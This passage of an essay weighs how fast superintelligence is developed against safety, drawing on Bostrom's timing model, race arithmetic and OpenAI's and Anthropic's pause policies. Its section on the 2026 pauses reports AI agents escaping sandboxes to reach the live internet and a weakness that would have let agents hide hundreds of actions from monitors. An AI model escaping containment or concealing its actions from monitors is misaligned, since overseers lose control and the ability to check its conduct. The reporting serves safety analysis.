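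His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

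Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. People die at a rate of *m₀* = 1/40 a year before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that comes out negative. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. With a starting risk below about 18.6%, the formula says to launch immediately, which is a long way from the 2% that Aaronson was willing to accept.

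The answer also depends heavily on how we value future years. For a starting risk of 20% and the same rate of progress, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8.1 months |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | None |
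| The same again, but each extra year adds less than the one before | 1.1 years |

All of these assumptions are defensible, so the model can't tell a developer whether to launch today or in two and a half years.

The model is more useful for judging short delays. At a starting risk of 10%, a three-month wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 9.45%. In the model, about 1 person in 160 dies during those three months, so the wait must lower everyone's chance of dying in the launch by nearly as much. The model also overstates deaths during the wait, because its death rate of 1 in 40 a year is about three times the real one. (At 170,000 deaths a day, a little under 0.8% of the world's eight billion people die each year.) At the real rate, a reduction of less than 0.2 percentage points would be enough to justify the three months.

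Bostrom also thinks that the best time to pause is after the system exists but before its general release. Researchers can then study the system itself in a constrained environment, and he expects them to make rapid progress for some weeks or months, until they have solved the easy problems. He summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". So although his paper mostly favours speed, it supports slower, safer testing at the stage when developers are most eager to finish.

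### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer evasive, because Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusions while policymakers act on them. He also objects that the calculation ignores what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. His guess is plausible, though not based on a survey. Bostrom also never mentions consent, and Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

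Averages also don't show who bears the harm. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years would then pass his first test, because 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, which is more than 40. Most people would call such a launch monstrous. Bostrom could answer that if nobody knows who will survive, the gamble improves everyone's prospects. This is how Frick judges risks, and it has the same difficulty here as in the case of the hostages in opaque boxes.

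In ordinary decisions, a developer has a stronger case for going faster when it counts the benefits of the particular model it wants to release, such as the patients who would get a better diagnosis during a three-month delay. A company could multiply 170,000 deaths a day by 90 days and claim that taking three months to build a closed network would lead to 15 million deaths, but that is right only if building the network delays superintelligence by the full three months. If other research continues while engineers build it, the delay may be a few days or nothing.

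### Harm in the meantime

The second drawback of delay is that other harms continue in the meantime. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered viruses, that superintelligence might help prevent. He concludes that a delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is the larger danger, and to increase it if the other dangers are larger.

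The same comparison applies on a smaller scale to the hospital model with faulty doses and to a software flaw that criminals might find first. In the hospital case, suspending the model could remove much of the reason to hurry.

Slower work can also shorten the time people are exposed to a security flaw. In September 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own closed environments. In the process, it found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version, so people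 kept using vulnerable software for months. Finding the flaw earlier would have been better, which is a real argument for speed, but OpenAI found it in a closed test, and it isn't obvious that testing with an open connection would have revealed it any sooner.

### Marginal risk

The argument about rivals depends on marginal risk, the risk an action adds to what would exist without it. Suppose a free model already gives anyone expert help writing fraudulent emails. A second model that gives the same help adds very little danger, so a developer that spends three months teaching its model to refuse will protect hardly anyone.

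This reasoning applies to some releases but very few live tests. If a company's agent breaks into a clinic during a live test, the clinic suffers that harm in addition to any harm from other companies' agents. Almost all of the test's risk is therefore marginal, however careless rivals are.

OpenAI adopted the argument in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its most dangerous models need. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

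OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify GPT-6 Astra as its first model with critical hacking ability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company, regardless of what other developers did, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as including a commitment to pause. Anthropic changed this commitment in a comprehensive rewrite of the policy in February 2026. The version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry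 and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint achieves little unless others join in. If one developer paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Some of its commitments apply when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

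OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has released something, which outsiders can check much more easily than the forecast that led Anthropic to relax its promise. On the other hand, offering to be careful if rivals are too gives them a reason to agree, which an unconditional promise doesn't.

### An excuse that every company can use

If OpenAI and Anthropic may each relax their safeguards because of the other, both can end up with weaker safeguards than either wanted. OpenAI's third condition doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose a company relaxes its safeguards and raises the overall risk by 5%, an increase it doesn't consider meaningful. A competitor then measures from the new level and does the same. After ten such steps, the risk has risen by 63%. A company could avoid the problem by always measuring from a fixed point, such as the risk if every developer had kept its original safeguards.

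Critics of Anthropic's change worry that it gives other developers less reason to keep their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise its promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. But bystanders most need such a promise when competition is intense, so one that lapses then is of little use to them.

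One argument for going faster is that a company can hold back and still protect nobody. If three competitors will release equally dangerous models next month whatever it does, its restraint makes patients and clinics no safer, and it may lose influence it could have used to make the others more careful. This argument is serious and sometimes correct, depending on how much safer the company is than its rivals, how far it would fall behind, and how the rivals would respond.

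### The race in numbers

Suppose that whichever company leads the race will build an AI that might cause a catastrophe. To use invented numbers, if one developer works fast, it has a 25% chance of leading, and its AI carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If it works slowly, its chance of leading falls to 10%, and its AI's risk falls to 10%. Its rivals' AIs carry a 30% risk either way.

| Route | Risk if the developer leads | Risk if a rival leads | Total |
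|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.25 × 15% = 3.75% | 0.75 × 30% = 22.5% | 26.25% |
| Slow | 0.10 × 10% = 1% | 0.90 × 30% = 27% | 28% |

The fast route is safer overall by 1.75 percentage points, even though it makes the developer's own AI more dangerous. So the argument for racing can work, but small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

Rivals may respond to the developer's speed by taking fewer precautions. If their risk rises above about 32.3% on the fast route, that route loses its advantage, because 3.75% + 0.75 × 32.3% ≈ 28%. A slower pace could instead lead rivals to reduce their risk, and if it fell to 28%, the slow route would be slightly better. A developer that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed has left out the most important factor. If it helped start the race, its case for speed also relies partly on an emergency it created.

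The company must also be right about how dangerous its rivals are. With the other figures unchanged, going fast reduces the total risk only if the rivals' risk is above about 18%. Suppose four companies are equally likely to lead, and each knows that its own fast route carries a 15% risk but believes that the others carry 30%. They all go fast, and the total risk is 15%, when it would have been 10% if they had all gone slowly. Each company reasoned well from a false belief about the others, and companies that keep their safety work secret are likely to form such beliefs.

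Some people will object to the calculation even if every number is right, because the fast route raises the chance that the developer itself causes the catastrophe from 1% to 3.75% in order to make a catastrophe caused by somebody else less likely. If harm we cause counts for more than about 1.6 times as much as harm we fail to prevent, the slower route is better. The fast route's advantage of 1.75 percentage points may also be too small for a lesser-evil justification, especially when it is based on guesses.

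An agreement to slow down would reduce risk far more than going faster would. If all the companies slowed down together, the developer could keep its 0.25 chance of leading, with a 10% risk if it led. If the rivals' risk also fell, say to 20%, the total risk would be 17.5%. That is nearly nine points below the fast route's total, while choosing the fast route over the slow one lowers the total by less than two points.

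### The pauses of 2026

The example assumes that slowing down more than halves the developer's chance of leading. Real companies slowed down several times in 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and these cases provide some evidence about that assumption.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
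| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

In August, OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company moved resources from frontier training to safety. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and training resumed on 1 October.

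The 11 days produced useful information. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and misconfigurations that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired these before resuming. This fits Bostrom's prediction that safety work goes quickly once researchers can work on the real system. But 11 days may not have been long enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

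Some of the losses from going slower are visible. Anthropic moved product engineers to other work, and OpenAI gave up its GPT-6.1 Astra launch. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. If that applied to all of its training, the company would get about a sixth less work done on the same machines, so it would lose as much work in every 66 days of monitored training as it did in the 11-day pause. Permanent precautions may therefore set companies back more than the pauses that made headlines.

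OpenAI has kept some of those precautions. In November, it said it was "pacing the development and release" of its models, and acknowledged that its new requirements, which include safety cases, "slow the pace of model releases". It now trains frontier models without live internet access. These measures don't seem to have stopped it from competing, since its GPT-6.2 Astra later solved AISI's Zero Energy range.

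So the claim that a leading company can't slow down was false for delays of this length. A developer that says it can't wait two weeks to check a sandbox now has to explain why it differs from OpenAI, which stopped twice in two months. The example also supports waiting. With the rivals' risk at 30%, the slow route is better as long as the developer keeps at least a 0.19 chance of leading, and it is hard to believe that an 11-day pause would reduce a leading company's chance below that.

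### Why short pauses say little about long ones

A company can make up for a short pause in ways that would not work for a year. Researchers can analyse old results, and engineers can do repairs they had put off. Customers hardly notice, because they can keep using the models already on sale. After several months, this work runs out, and customers and staff start to leave. The cost of a year's delay could therefore be much more than 33 times the cost of an 11-day delay.

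The two companies also stopped at around the same time and for similar reasons, so neither pause was a clear case of one company holding back while its main rival moved ahead. Both companies chose what to stop, and most public information about the pauses comes from them. Nobody can observe where OpenAI would be now if it had continued.

Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one where the leader uses up some of its own lead. It needs no new regulator, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But in 2026 he judged that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. With luck, that is long enough for a closed network that takes three months, but it is far too short for the waits of several years that are best in his own model when the risk is high.

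A longer pause would need other companies, and probably governments, to join. Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Companies might keep accumulating better chips and methods, so that AI would jump ahead when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. He gives no probabilities for these, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully but only a weak reason to reject one.

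In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: bringing in embedded evaluators, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Embedded evaluators could make a pause easier to trust by giving each company better evidence of what the others are doing, but they don't slow anyone down. OpenAI also called that month for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

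Until there is an agreement, a developer that rejects a longer delay should estimate how much each month of waiting would reduce its chance of leading. Suppose our developer loses two percentage points a month and must complete the whole wait to cut its risk from 15% to 10%. If the wait takes three months, its chance of leading falls from 25% to 19%, and waiting is just about worthwhile. If it takes four, the chance falls to 17%, and the developer would do better to go fast unless it can persuade a rival to wait as well.
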